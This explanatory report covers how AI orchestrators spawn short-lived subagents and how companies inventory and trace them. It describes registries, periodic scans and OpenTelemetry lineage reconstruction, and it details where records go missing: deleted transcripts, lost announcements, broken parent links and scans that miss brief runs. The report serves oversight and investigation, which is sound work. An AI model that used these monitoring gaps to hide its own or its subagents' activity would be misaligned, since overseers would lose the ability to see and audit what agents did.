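# Discovering and monitoring short-lived AI agents: what orchestrator logs and compute traces reveal

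## What is a dynamically spawned agent, and how does one come and go?

A dynamically spawned agent is an AI agent that another program, usually itself an AI agent, starts during a task. The new agent does one piece of the work, returns a result and stops, often within a minute or two. The person who requested the work may never learn that the agent existed. Developers of coding assistants made the practice common during 2025 and 2026, and some of their products can now start hundreds of these agents for a single request. Once an agent has stopped, anyone who wants to know what it did has to rely on records, mostly those that the surrounding software saved.

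An *agent* is a language model run in a loop with tools. The model reads text and writes either an answer or a request to use a tool, such as running a command, opening a web page or changing a file. Ordinary software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the model writes a final answer. Simon Willison's *7 posts tagged “sub-agents”* quotes a shorter definition from Anthropic, "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". An *agent run* is one execution of the loop, from the first model call to the last.

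The *orchestrator* is the software, or the agent using it, that starts other agents, gives them tasks and collects their results. A *subagent* is an agent run started by another agent run, its *parent*. To *spawn* an agent is to start it while the system is already working. The *transcript* is the stored record of a run's messages, tool calls and, if the developer keeps it, the model's written reasoning. Agents that run code often do so in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment that limits the damage they can do elsewhere. To reach a mailbox or a company database, an agent needs a *credential*, meaning a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof that the holder is allowed access.

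Agents usually spawn subagents to save space in their *context window*, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. The output of a long search or a test run soon fills it, so a subagent does that work in its own context window and returns a summary. The other reason is speed, since several subagents can work at the same time. In October 2025 Willison asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to document part of one of his projects with subagents. It started five, which each took between 73 and 115 seconds and made 84 tool calls in total.

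### Definitions in advance, tasks on the spot

Some subagents have a written definition before they start. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, this is a text file with a name, a description of when to use the agent and standing instructions, plus optional settings such as permitted tools. A team can keep these files under version control and review them like any other code. Claude Code also has built-in types, including Explore, which searches a codebase without write access, and a general-purpose agent that can use every tool available to subagents. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has three built-in types, called default, worker and explorer.

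The task is not in the definition, though, because the parent model writes it when delegating. For a general-purpose agent, the task message contains nearly everything that distinguishes one run from another. An investigator who reads the definition file afterwards learns which tools the agent could use, but little about what the parent told it to do.

Claude Code can also spawn agents with no definition of their own. A *fork* starts with a copy of the parent's whole conversation and the same tools and instructions. In a dynamic workflow, the model writes a short JavaScript program that spawns the agents. One sample script in Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* has an agent list every file of a certain type in a folder, then starts another agent for each file. The total number of agents is therefore unknown until the first agent returns its list. Claude Code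 saves the script to a file, so the plan can still be read afterward.

The word "agent" can be confusing because in OpenAI's *Agents API*, a service for running agents that OpenAI manages, it means the configuration (model, instructions, tools). The instance that does the work is called a *session*. OpenAI's *Agents* reference page documents calls to create, list and delete stored configurations. The list call returns reusable configurations, each of which may have run many times or never.

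### The life of one subagent

OpenClaw is an open-source agent program that people use through chat services such as Discord. The May 2026 version of its developers' documentation, *Sub-agents*, covers every stage from the spawn call to the archive.

In OpenClaw, spawning begins when the parent model writes a tool call named `sessions_spawn`. The call must contain a task description, and can also include a label, a model, a time limit and the name of an agent definition. OpenClaw immediately returns a run identifier and a session key for the child, and the parent continues without waiting. By then there are at least two records of the spawn. The parent's transcript contains the call, including the wording of the task, and the run has its own entry as a background task with a status. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* describes how OpenAI's service records a spawn, with an event that gives the new subagent's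 ID and an item that identifies the agent that requested it. The item can show as completed as soon as the spawn succeeds, so it is not evidence that the subagent finished its task.

The software then creates the child's context and identity. By default, the child gets a clean transcript with the task and two files of standing instructions, but the parent can ask for a fork instead. The child's identity is its session key, in the form `agent:<agentId>:subagent:<uuid>`, where the last part is meant to be unique. In the May design, the key of a subagent's own child contained its parent's key, so the key alone showed its parentage. By September, according to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, OpenClaw used flat keys below the first level and stored the lineage separately, so anyone who finds one of those keys in a log also needs the stored lineage to identify the parent.

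Next the child needs a workspace and credentials, but providing them often creates nothing new to record. If a parent runs in a sandbox, OpenClaw refuses to spawn a child outside it. But OpenClaw looks up credentials by agent definition rather than by session, with a shared pool as a fallback, and no setting isolates an agent from that pool. In OpenAI's service, subagents share the main agent's file system and inherit its credentials for outside tools. A database may therefore receive the same key from a subagent as it would from the parent, so nobody can tell from the key which one made the request. Claude Code can give a subagent a temporary copy of the code repository and automatically removes the copy if the subagent changed nothing.

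Then the loop runs. OpenClaw sets no time limit unless someone configures one. Every model message, tool call and result is added to the transcript, which is the fullest record of the run, but some systems don't keep all of it in one place. OpenAI's event stream can leave out the text of messages between agents, so an application that saved only the stream may have an incomplete record. The rest is in saved items and turns, where a programmer can also look up which subagent ran a given command.

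In a Claude Code workflow, an agent whose output stalls restarts from the same prompt, up to five times, and each attempt begins without the transcript of the previous one. An abandoned attempt's file edits remain in place, but the successful attempt's transcript does not account for them. Resuming a finished subagent in Claude Code starts a new run under the old ID, so counting IDs can undercount runs.

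When the model has written its last answer, OpenClaw "announces" the result to the parent, along with a status, the running time, the token count and the location of the transcript. The status comes from the software, so it is better evidence than the model's own account of how things went. OpenClaw instructs the parent to rewrite the result in a normal voice for the user and to keep the metadata internal. Where subagents have children, each level receives announcements only from the level directly below, so a grandchild's work is summarized twice before it reaches the main agent.

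OpenClaw also loses any announcements still pending when its gateway, the central process, restarts. It posts no announcement if the subagent replies with a fixed code word.

By default, OpenClaw archives the session after sixty minutes. It adds "deleted" to the transcript's file name but leaves the file in the same folder. Choosing `delete` in the spawn call only makes the renaming happen sooner. OpenClaw does permanently remove background-task entries, after seven days if they are finished and after 24 hours if their status is "lost". According to another part of the documentation, the developers have removed the shared task ledger altogether, so these entries belong to the mid-2026 design and may not exist in a current installation.

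An agent that has ended disappears from the live view before it disappears from other records. OpenClaw shows ended child agents only for a short time. In Claude Code, a successful subagent's row disappears from the screen immediately, though a command can still show its details for 30 seconds. Its transcript file remains for 30 days by default.

### Cloudflare's registry of children

Cloudflare, which hosts websites and applications for other companies, offers programmers a toolkit for building agents. Its *Sub-agents*, from July 2026, describes a subagent as a small program with its own database, on the same machine as its parent. The programmer gives it a class (the kind of agent, say `Researcher`) and a name (say `research-1`). The first call with that name creates the child, and later calls return the same child with its data intact. Cloudflare recommends subagents for long-lived things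 such as chats and documents, so one child may go through many agent runs. Short jobs can use them too. For a chat agent that dispatches another within a single turn, Cloudflare adds a layer with its own registry of runs.

The toolkit keeps a registry on the parent's side that lists each child's class, name and creation time, but not its task, end time or result. A child can read its full ancestry, from the root down to its direct parent. While the agents exist, their relationships are therefore easy to trace from either the parent or the child.

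Stopping and deleting are separate operations. Aborting a child ends its execution but leaves its database, and the next call starts it again. Deleting a child wipes its database, deletes all of its descendants and removes its registry entry. The child's own code can call a `destroy` method to have the parent delete it. A later call with the same name creates a new child with an empty database, so two unrelated agents could both be named `research-1` on the same afternoon. The child's database also holds the toolkit's records of any *workflows* (longer background jobs) that the child started. The parent does not list these workflows automatically, and deleting the child deletes the records.

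A programmer can write a separate log before deleting anything, but deletion does not require one. An investigator who looks a day later has to find a renamed file in OpenClaw and may have no file at all in Cloudflare's design.

### How many at once, and how deep

Willison (2026) noted in March that coding agents widely support subagents. Codex has them on by default, and on the Ultra setting, ChatGPT can delegate work without the user asking. The developers' documentation from September to November 2026 gives the following limits.

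| Product | Agents at once, by default | Other limits | Documentation |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Claude Code, ordinary subagents | 20 per session | three layers deep; no cap on the session's total | Anthropic, November |
| Claude Code, dynamic workflows | 16, adjustable up to 256 | 1,000 agents per workflow run | Anthropic, October |
| OpenAI Agents API | 6, not counting the main agent | the programmer can set another number | OpenAI, October |
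| OpenClaw | 8 overall, 5 active children per session | five layers deep | OpenClaw, September |

Users can change most of these, and Claude Code does not enforce its limit of 20 in sessions that use a setting called ultracode. The ceilings are well above ordinary use. Anthropic says workflows use "dozens to hundreds of agents per run", but Claude Code's default guidance is for the model to aim for fewer than ten, and a warning normally appears once a workflow schedules more than 25. OpenClaw's default nesting depth rose from one layer of subagents in May 2026 to five by September.

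A cap on simultaneous agents does little to limit the total number. If each subagent took 100 seconds, about the average in Willison's 2025 example, a Claude Code session that kept its 20 slots full for an hour would complete 720 agent runs, but a list taken at any moment would show only 20.

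## Why is it hard to list the agents an organisation is running?

A company can keep an accurate list of its agents and still miss almost every agent that ran on a given day, partly because the runs are short and partly because people mean different things by "agent". For instance, a complete list of agent definitions may contain nothing about runs.

### One job, five totals

Suppose a software company has agents check its code every night. At ten past two, an orchestrator lists 40 changed files and spawns a subagent for each, to look for mistakes and fix the small ones. The 40 subagents share one definition, called `reviewer`, and use a cheaper model than the orchestrator. A program on one server runs all the loops in a single *process* (what the operating system counts as one running copy of a program). Every agent logs in to the code repository through the same account.

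| What someone counts | Total for one night | Where the number comes from |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Agent definitions | 2 | configuration files |
| Agent runs | 41 | the orchestrator's log |
| Processes | 1 | the server's operating system |
| Accounts | 1 | the repository's access log |
| Models | 2 | the model provider's bill |

After a week, the number of runs has reached 287. If the program restarts each night, there have been seven processes. The other totals have not changed. All of these counts are correct. Somebody deciding which agents to allow would want the definitions, while somebody investigating which agent broke a file would need the runs.

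A company's existing list of accounts may not show how many agents it is running, because many agents, or several agents and a person, may share one account. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes research on cloud security, reports survey results in *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Among respondents, 43% said their agents relied on shared service accounts, and 31% let agents work under employees' own identities.

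Commercial hosting adds more units that a customer might count. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), hosts agents in a service called AgentCore Runtime. AWS's *microVMs* distinguishes four units. A *runtime* is the deployed agent program, and each change to its configuration creates a new *version*. An *endpoint* is an address that points to one version. A *session* is one conversation or job and gets its own small virtual machine, which AWS destroys when the session ends.

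A session is the closest of these to an agent run, but it can include several requests, and a customer who reuses an old session's ID gets a new machine under the same ID. Counting runtimes doesn't reliably give the number of agents either. AWS added a second kind of hosting in August 2026. According to Tarre (2026), in *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents*, it lets customers put several agents in a single runtime, with shared sessions that can last up to 14 days.

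### What a periodic scan catches

Many inventories depend on scanning, in which software checks every machine or cloud account at fixed intervals and records what it finds. This works well for things that persist, such as definition files and installed programs, but whether a scan finds a run depends on how long the run lasts.

Suppose a scan takes place every *T* seconds and a run lasts *d* seconds, where *d* is less than *T*. A scan catches the run only if the run began during the *d* seconds before the scan. If runs start evenly through the day, the probability that a run is caught is *d*/*T*. By Little's law, a standard result about queues, the average number of runs alive at once equals the rate at which runs start multiplied by their average length.

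If a company has 10,000 agent runs a day and each lasts 90 seconds, about 10 are running at any moment on average (10,000 × 90 / 86,400 seconds in a day). Each run lasts 90 of the 3,600 seconds between hourly scans, so the scans catch 2.5% of the day's runs, finding 250 and missing 9,750.

Scanning more often helps, but the interval has to be much shorter to catch every run. A scan every five minutes still misses 70% of runs. A scan every minute detects every run at least once and half of them twice, which produces 15,000 detections for 10,000 runs. The scanner then needs a stable identifier for each run to avoid counting it twice.

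Real runs vary in length, which skews the sample towards long ones. Suppose 9,000 of the runs last 30 seconds and the other 1,000 last ten and a half minutes. The average is still 90 seconds and the hourly scans still catch about 250 runs, but about 175 of those (70%) are long ones, although long runs are only a tenth of the total. Studying only the runs in the inventory would therefore give a poor idea of what the agents usually do.

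The scans can be used to estimate the total number of runs. If they find about 10 runs alive on average, and the average lifetime is 90 seconds, Little's law gives about 10,000 runs a day. The average lifetime has to come from another source, because scans catch long runs more often than short ones. In the mixed example, the runs that the scans catch last 450 seconds on average, and using that figure would give an estimate of only 2,000 runs a day. Even a good estimate of the total doesn't provide the names, tasks or parents of the 9,750 runs that the scans missed.

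The formula also assumes that start times are spread evenly, but those of scheduled jobs are not. If the nightly code check begins at ten past two and finishes before three, a scan on the hour will miss all 41 runs every night.

The count also depends on whether a scan looks for machines or for runs. By default, AWS keeps a session's virtual machine for 15 minutes after its last activity. If each 90-second run had its own session, and nothing else stopped the machine, it would exist for 990 seconds. An hourly scan would then catch 27.5% of the machines instead of 2.5%. It would find about 115 at a time, of which only about 10 would be doing any work. AWS lets customers shorten the idle period to 60 seconds, which would reduce the share caught to about 4% and could make it look as if the company had removed most of its agents.

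### What goes into a registry

A *registry* is a catalogue of agents that a company keeps, usually with an approval step. AWS Agent Registry has been generally available since August 2026, and AWS (2026) presents it largely as a way for teams to find existing agents and tools instead of rebuilding them.

Each record has a unique name, a type and a description of what it lists, according to AWS's *Comprehensive registry migration guide*. For an agent, the description can be an *agent card*, a document that describes what the agent can do and how other software can reach it. Agent cards come from the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between agents. The registry can refresh the card from a web address. A card is of little use for a subagent that only its parent can reach, since nobody else will look it up.

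AWS (2026) explained when the preview opened in April that a person can type an entry into the registry or give it the address of a live agent, from which it fetches the description. A human curator must normally approve the record before colleagues can find it, although a company can choose automatic approval. A subagent that runs for 90 seconds would normally finish long before a curator opened its draft record.

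The third route is automatic detection. According to AWS, the registry searches a customer's accounts for AgentCore runtimes and gateways (a gateway gives agents access to tools) and creates one record for each. It doesn't create a record for each session, so a runtime that handled 10,000 sessions yesterday has one entry, as does a runtime that nobody used. The first search can take up to 20 minutes, and a customer needs a separate registry for each AWS region.

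Automatic detection can count too many agents as well as too few. AWS labels every runtime it detects as an agent, because the software cannot distinguish an agent from a server that only offers tools to agents. A person can relabel the tool servers afterwards.

Deletion is the bigger problem for an investigator. When a customer deletes a runtime, the registry removes its record, and when an account leaves the organisation, the registry removes all the records detected from it. The registry therefore stays close to what is deployed now, but it is a poor guide to what was deployed last month.

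Readers usually need to consider whether a company's stated total counts kinds of agent or running instances. InfoQ (2026) reported that Zuora, an early user of the registry, deploys 50 agents across its sales, finance, product and developer teams. That figure almost certainly counts kinds. As of April, AWS planned to add operational data to the registry's records, including how often each agent is invoked. This would show whether an entry represented ten calls or ten thousand, but not what happened during those calls.

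According to Microsoft, Agent 365 holds the inventory of agents, while Entra Agent ID gives agents identities and controls what they may access. Administrators who look only in Entra see only the agents that have an Agent ID. Microsoft's *blueprints* are templates for classes of agents, and every agent created from a blueprint inherits its permissions and policies. Microsoft compares an Agent ID to the identities that companies assign to users, apps and devices. Those identities are long-lived, and one can be used for any number of runs.

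Microsoft's inventory depends on several feeds, and each has gaps. Agents made on Microsoft's own platforms can get an Agent ID automatically, but some older blueprints may not appear in the inventory until somebody registers them. For agents on Amazon, Google, Salesforce and Databricks platforms, a preview feature copies entries into the inventory only when an administrator presses a button, so any changes since the last copy are missing. Microsoft has promised scheduled copying in a later release.

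Microsoft (2025) promoted its registry as a "single source of truth", but The AI Economy's *AWS Unveils Agent Registry to Bring Order to Enterprise AI Sprawl* lists competing products from Google, ServiceNow, Okta and Kong. These cover different layers, such as compliance, identity and tool access, and the newsletter predicts that companies will use several at once. Adding the registries' totals together can count the same agent twice, because an agent hosted on Amazon can have an entry in Amazon's registry and a copy in Microsoft's.

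### Unapproved agents and the surveys that count them

Registries work best for agents that somebody has declared. Security staff call the rest *shadow* agents, meaning that employees use them without the security team's knowledge or approval. These may be coding assistants on laptops, or small scripts that call a model and have access to company systems. Microsoft (2026) added a page to Agent 365 that shows which Windows devices have such agents, starting with OpenClaw, and lets administrators block common ways of running it.

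Searches for unapproved "shadow" agents are not designed to find unlisted runs of approved ones. If a company has approved Claude Code, an engineer who starts a workflow with 200 subagents has broken no rule and installed nothing new, yet none of the 200 will be in the inventory.

Most of the evidence about unapproved agents comes from companies that sell tools for finding or controlling them. The Cloud Security Alliance published four relevant surveys between February and April 2026. Such a company paid for each survey and wrote the questionnaire with the Alliance's analysts, who then interpreted the answers. The percentages describe the IT and security professionals who replied online and may not hold for companies in general.

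| Sponsor | Responses | When | Result |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Strata Identity | 285 | September–October 2025 | 21% keep a real-time registry or inventory of agents |
| Zenity | 445 | September and November 2025 | 54% report between 1 and 100 unsanctioned agents |
| Token Security | 418 | January 2026 | 82% found an unknown agent or workflow in the past year |
| Aembit | 228 | January 2026 | 43% have agents that use shared service accounts |

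The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) reports that 82% of enterprises had, within a year, discovered at least one agent or workflow that their security or IT staff had not known about. One forgotten script would be enough for a company to be counted. In its press release, the Alliance (2026) said that 82% of enterprises "have unknown AI agents in their environments", but the finding is narrower, since an agent that a company has discovered is no longer unknown to it.

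The Alliance contrasts this figure with the 68% of respondents who were confident that they could see their agents, and calls that confidence misplaced. It may be, particularly as 41% had made such discoveries several times. But a company that searches carefully will also find more agents than a company that never looks, so some of the 82% may reflect careful searching. The survey data can't distinguish between these explanations, and the share could rise as companies get better at searching.

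*The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026) reports that in the Strata survey, another 32% had records that were not real-time, 32% planned to build a registry within a year, 8% had none and 9% were unsure. A registry could reasonably count as "real-time" if it adds an entry the moment someone deploys a new agent program, even if it never lists the program's runs.

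The respondents may also have been counting different things. In the same survey, 58% reported having between 1 and 100 deployed agents, and the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) took the answers as a sign of confusion about what an autonomous agent is. The imaginary company with 10,000 runs a day could truthfully answer "between 1 and 100" if all its runs came from a dozen agent definitions.

Zenity's survey has a similar weakness, since its range of 1 to 100 groups a company with one stray script with a company that has a hundred. Its figures on ownership and platforms are more useful. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), only 15% of respondents said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. The Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) adds that 5% used a single agent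 platform and 43% used four or more. Whatever the exact percentages, a company with four platforms and no clear owners would plausibly lose track of some agents.

### 18,000 agents against 300 approved

The security company CrowdStrike sells software that places a sensor on each *endpoint*, such as a laptop or a server. In September 2026 it introduced Falcon Guardian, which uses the sensor to find and control agents. CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, said in his keynote that a Fortune 500 customer had approved 300 agents but found 18,000 when it turned on discovery in August.

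Columbus (2026), in *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running*, reported that all 18,000 agents appeared on the first day and that they included Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Kiro. These are coding products, and thousands of employees could each have a copy. CrowdStrike (2026) says the inventory covers "every running and dormant agent". Because the count includes dormant agents and was complete on the first day, it looks very much like a count of installed copies.

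CrowdStrike (2026) explains that customers use Falcon Guardian to decide which types of agent may run, so the 300 may be a count of types rather than individual agents. If the customer had approved 300 types, an average of 60 copies of each would account for all 18,000, and there might be no unapproved agents.

That reading also has a problem, because 300 is a lot of types for one company. Techzine's *CrowdStrike Falcon update makes the endpoint the hub for AI security* reports that the same sensor had detected about 1,800 different AI applications across CrowdStrike's customers, in nearly 160 million installations. The 300 may therefore have been individual copies or users. Subtraction gives 17,700 unapproved agents only if both numbers are in the same unit and the 300 approved agents are among those found. CrowdStrike would not tell Columbus how many of the 17,700 were shadow AI.

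CrowdStrike has also told investors that companies have roughly 90 agents per employee, citing outside research it did not name. At that ratio, a company with 18,000 agents would have 200 employees, far too few for the Fortune 500. Either the two figures count different things or the ratio is badly wrong for this customer.

The case is still decent evidence that a large company can have far more agent software on its machines than its approval list suggests. But the 18,000 figure doesn't show how many times agents ran, because a copy of Claude Code, for example, adds one to the count whether it starts no agents or hundreds in an hour.

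### Are registries worth keeping?

The main reasons to keep a registry are to establish who owns each agent and to remove agents that are no longer needed. AWS's *AGENTSUS03-BP04 Decommission unused agents and prevent agent sprawl* recommends that every deployed agent have a named owner, a stated purpose and a record of how often people use it. Teams review the whole list each quarter and retire unwanted agents in set stages. The review needs human judgment, because an agent that prepares tax returns may be idle for most of the year and still be necessary. Microsoft applies part of this at creation by requiring a blueprint to name a sponsor, although an owner is optional.

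The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) reports that in the Token Security survey, only 21% of respondents had a formal process for retiring agents, and only 19% were highly confident that they retired them fully. An abandoned agent program can keep its credentials for years, so a quarterly review is frequent enough for programs of this kind.

A registry can also help to stop agents, within limits. Disabling a Microsoft blueprint shuts down every agent created from it, which is much quicker than finding them one at a time. Blocking a registry entry can be a weaker measure. According to Semperis' *The Agent Registry*, a block stops people from installing or using the agent in supported Microsoft 365 products, whereas disabling the agent's identity affects its ability to log in.

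A registry doesn't show which agents are running. An agent's entry is the same before, during and after a run, and it includes neither the task its parent agent wrote nor a list of the agents it started. This may not matter to people who use registries for approval, since they want to control kinds of agent and would have no use for 10,000 entries a day. It becomes a problem when a company treats the registry as its record of activity and discovers after an incident that it doesn't record individual runs.

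A good registry entry for the nightly code check would list the engineer responsible for `reviewer`, the systems `reviewer` may use and the date of its last review. If one of the 40 subagents damaged a file, an investigator could use the entry to find the engineer, but the engineer would have to open the orchestrator's log to find out which subagent did it.

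## How can the family tree of agents be rebuilt from orchestrator logs?

The engineer who opens the orchestrator's log after the nightly code check will find records from 41 agent runs mixed together. Sorting them into a family tree, or *lineage*, depends mainly on the *parent link*, a field that identifies the run or operation that started each run. If every run has a correct parent link, a short program can rebuild the tree by matching identifiers. This is harder when a link or a whole log is missing.

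### Spans, traces and passing on the context

Web engineers faced the same problem years earlier, because a single click can set off work on dozens of servers. They solved it with *distributed tracing*, in which each program records its operations as *spans*. A span has a name, a start and end time, and labelled details called *attributes*. It also has its own ID, the ID of its parent span, and the ID of its *trace*, the set of spans for one request.

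A program can fill in the parent's ID only if its caller supplies it, a step engineers call *context propagation*. Web programs usually do this with a header named `traceparent`, which holds the trace ID and the caller's span ID. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) apply the method to agents. A trace might start with a user's prompt to a planning agent, and every later operation becomes a span in that trace.

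Suppose the orchestrator's span has the ID `a1` in trace `t9` (real IDs are much longer). When the orchestrator spawns a `reviewer`, it passes on both values. The reviewer's span gets a new ID, `b2`, with `a1` as its parent. When the reviewer runs a test command, that command's span has `b2` as its parent. Anyone who finds the command in the log can follow the links back through `b2` to `a1`.

The links can also continue into other companies' tools. Many agents reach tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), the July 2026 MCP specification standardizes the names of the fields that carry trace context in a request. Several software kits were already passing this context on informally. With agreed names, one trace can run from the agent to the tool server and on to whatever that server calls.

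If the orchestrator's software doesn't pass on the context, the subagent's software usually starts a new trace with no parent. The subagent's spans are still linked to each other, but they look like a separate job. If this happened to all 40 reviewers, the log would contain 41 small traces instead of one tree. Sentry's *When agents orchestrate agents, who's watching?*, from a company that sells monitoring software, recommends that one trace ID follow the task through every handoff. It also points out that a flat list, in which all the spans have the same parent, is much less useful than a tree. The error in a flat list is easy to overlook because every span has a parent, but a subagent's child is recorded as its sibling.

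Some frameworks pass on only part of the information needed to rebuild the tree. In the AI modules for Drupal, a system for building websites, subagent spans are not true children of the caller's span. Parent and subagent calls share a thread tag, which shows that they belong together but not which one called the other. Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)* lists a separate, ad hoc attribute for the parent request, which a general-purpose dashboard is unlikely to use.

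AgentEnsemble, a framework for teams of agents, records the depth of each new delegation when a worker delegates again. But the event has no ID for the parent delegation, according to AgentEnsemble's *OpenTelemetry Tracing Fidelity*. If two workers were active at the time, the event alone does not show which of them delegated.

### OpenTelemetry's fields for agents

OpenTelemetry is an open, vendor-neutral standard for recording and collecting traces. Its *semantic conventions* fix attribute names so that different tools use the same name for the same thing. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sets out the names for agents. An `invoke_agent` span covers one invocation of an agent, an `execute_tool` span covers a tool call, and a `chat` span covers a model call. A `create_agent` span is mostly used when setting up agents on remote services.

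These are the attributes of an `invoke_agent` span that matter most for lineage:

| Attribute | Content | When the software should record it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | the kind of operation | always |
| `gen_ai.agent.name` | a readable name, such as `reviewer` | if available |
| `gen_ai.agent.id` | an identifier for the agent | if applicable |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | the session or thread | if available |
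| `error.type` | the kind of error | if the operation ended in one |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | the text the model received, including the task | only if someone switches it on |

None of them identifies the parent agent. The link to the parent is the ordinary parent ID that every span has, usually stored as `parent_span_id`. This ID often points to the `execute_tool` span for the spawn call, so to find the parent agent, a program has to follow the parent IDs upward until it reaches another `invoke_agent` span.

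The ID of the `invoke_agent` span distinguishes one run from another because it is different for each invocation. `gen_ai.agent.id` can't reliably do this. OpenTelemetry's sample value begins with `asst_`, the prefix OpenAI used for stored assistants, and a stored assistant can run any number of times, so all 40 reviewers could have the same agent ID.

At least two people have proposed more explicit fields. In the GitHub proposal *feat(gen-ai): add agent.node.\*, attributes for agent‑graph spans*, nadeemc2 (2025) suggested an attribute called `gen_ai.agent.parent_id` and others that describe each step of an agent's work. One reviewer objected that no defined span used the new attributes and that a span for each step would duplicate the existing ones for model and tool calls. In May 2025 the project moved the proposal, still open, to its list of blocked items.

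In April 2026, Krishnachaitanyakc proposed recording whether another agent triggered an invocation (*Add gen_ai.agent.invocation.trigger attribute to invoke_agent spans*). They argued that nesting shows only that agent B ran during agent A's work, and B may have started for an unrelated reason. This is a fair objection to treating every nested span as a decision by the parent model. If the transcript survives, the parent's spawn call is better evidence because it contains the request the model wrote.

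The conventions are unfinished. Greptime (2026), a database company, reported in May that they were still in "Development", the label for names that may change. OpenTelemetry's *Moved* announces that they have since moved to a separate repository. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the move took place in June and that the repository had no official release as of 21 August. A later edition of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds a span for whole workflows and separates local agents from remote ones. Existing tools should keep producing the older names until a user opts in to the new ones, so one company's logs may contain both.

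Vendors are adopting OpenTelemetry anyway. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic added a public beta of trace export to its developer platform in October. But two companies that use OpenTelemetry may keep very different evidence. Greptime's example for OpenAI's programming library leaves out prompts and answers unless someone enables them, whereas Sentry's AI integrations record both by default. With the library's defaults, an investigator could learn that a subagent ran but not what its task was.

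### Rebuilding the tree step by step

The procedure is much the same whether the records are spans, transcripts or lines in an orchestrator's own log.

1. **Collect the records.** Start with everything that has the right trace ID or session ID. Then search the same period for runs with no parent, since a subagent that lost its context will have a different trace ID.
2. **Remove duplicates.** Two copies of a span have the same span ID. Groves (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild*, warns that wrappers around a model library can also create duplicate spans. If the two spans have different IDs, the provider's response ID can show that they describe one model call. Repeated attempts at a task are separate events and should stay.
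3. **Join children to parents.** Look up each run's parent link among the remaining records and draw a line between the two runs.
4. **Resolve the orphans.** An *orphan* is a run whose parent is not in the collection. If its link names a missing run, add a placeholder for that run. If the link is empty, look for a spawn call with the same task text shortly before the orphan began, and mark any match as a guess.
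5. **Put the events in order.** Timestamps are enough if one machine wrote them all. Otherwise the clocks may disagree, and the links help to correct them, because a child cannot start before its parent spawns it. If a child seems to start 0.8 seconds too early, the clocks differ by at least that much.
6. **Mark how each run ended.** A run has *finished* if there is a record of its result and *failed* if there is a record of an error that ended it. Without either, its outcome is *unknown*.

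Suppose an investigator has six records from one trace, all written by the same machine. Depth is the number of steps from the top of the tree.

| Record ID | Time | Run | Event | Parent run | Depth |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| r1 | 02:10:00 | A | run starts | none | 0 |
| r2 | 02:10:04 | B | run starts | A | 1 |
| r2 | 02:10:04 | B | run starts | A | 1 |
| r3 | 02:10:31 | D | run starts | C | 2 |
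| r4 | 02:10:58 | D | run ends with an error | C | 2 |
| r5 | 02:11:20 | A | A receives B's final result | none | 0 |

One of the two r2 rows is a copy, which leaves five records from runs A, B and D. B's parent is A. D's parent is C, which has no records of its own. The software that started D wrote C's ID into D's record, so C must have existed, and the tree has four runs rather than three.

The records also show that A started C between 02:10:00 and 02:10:31. D was at depth 2, so C was at depth 1, and A is the only run at depth 0.

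```
A   unknown
├── B   finished
└── C   unknown, no log of its own
    └── D   failed
```

The last record from A shows it receiving B's result, so we can't tell whether A then carried on for an hour or crashed a second later. Nothing shows how C ended either. If D's transcript survives, it begins with the task C wrote, so at least that piece of C's output remains. C's other messages and tool calls are lost unless other systems recorded them.

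This inference holds only if the software, rather than a model, wrote the parent link and nobody altered it afterwards. C must also have had a child. If D's log had disappeared as well, these records would give no sign of either run. None of the 40 reviewers in the nightly code check has a child, so no child's record can reveal a missing reviewer. To find one, the investigator has to compare the transcripts with the orchestrator's 40 spawn calls.

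To estimate how often a run would stay hidden, suppose each log has a 10% chance of being lost, independently of the others, and every parent's log lists its spawn calls. A run whose own log is missing stays hidden only if its parent's log and all its children's logs are missing too. The probability of this is 10% for a run without children and 0.1% for a run with two. Real losses are seldom independent, though. Deleting one folder can remove the logs of a parent and all its children, so the number of runs in a rebuilt tree is best treated as a minimum.

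### Seventy subagents in Claude Code's files

*Can we see what an agent's sub-agents are doing?* tested several of these steps on files that Claude Code had left on one user's machine. The files covered three sessions, with a total of 70 subagents and 8,827 records. Because the sample is small and comes from a single user, other people's sessions may give quite different figures.

Claude Code writes two files for each subagent, a transcript and a companion file. The companion file gives the subagent's type, a one-line description of its task, its depth and the ID of the tool call that spawned it. If another subagent made that call, the file also identifies that subagent. An earlier count found 76, 44 and 20 subagents in the three sessions because it included both files for each one. The correct numbers were 38, 22 and 10.

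All 70 subagents had a link to a spawn call. The study searched the session transcripts for 32 of those calls and found 30 (94%). The other two belonged to subagents at depth 2, and their IDs appeared there only in other kinds of record. A parent link can therefore be present without leading to the record it names, which is a good reason to test the links rather than just count them.

In one session, three subagents started seven more, so a person who read only the main transcript would have counted three subagents instead of ten. In another session, the subagents' transcripts came to 200 MB and the main transcript to 101 MB, so about two thirds of the record was outside the file that the user normally sees.

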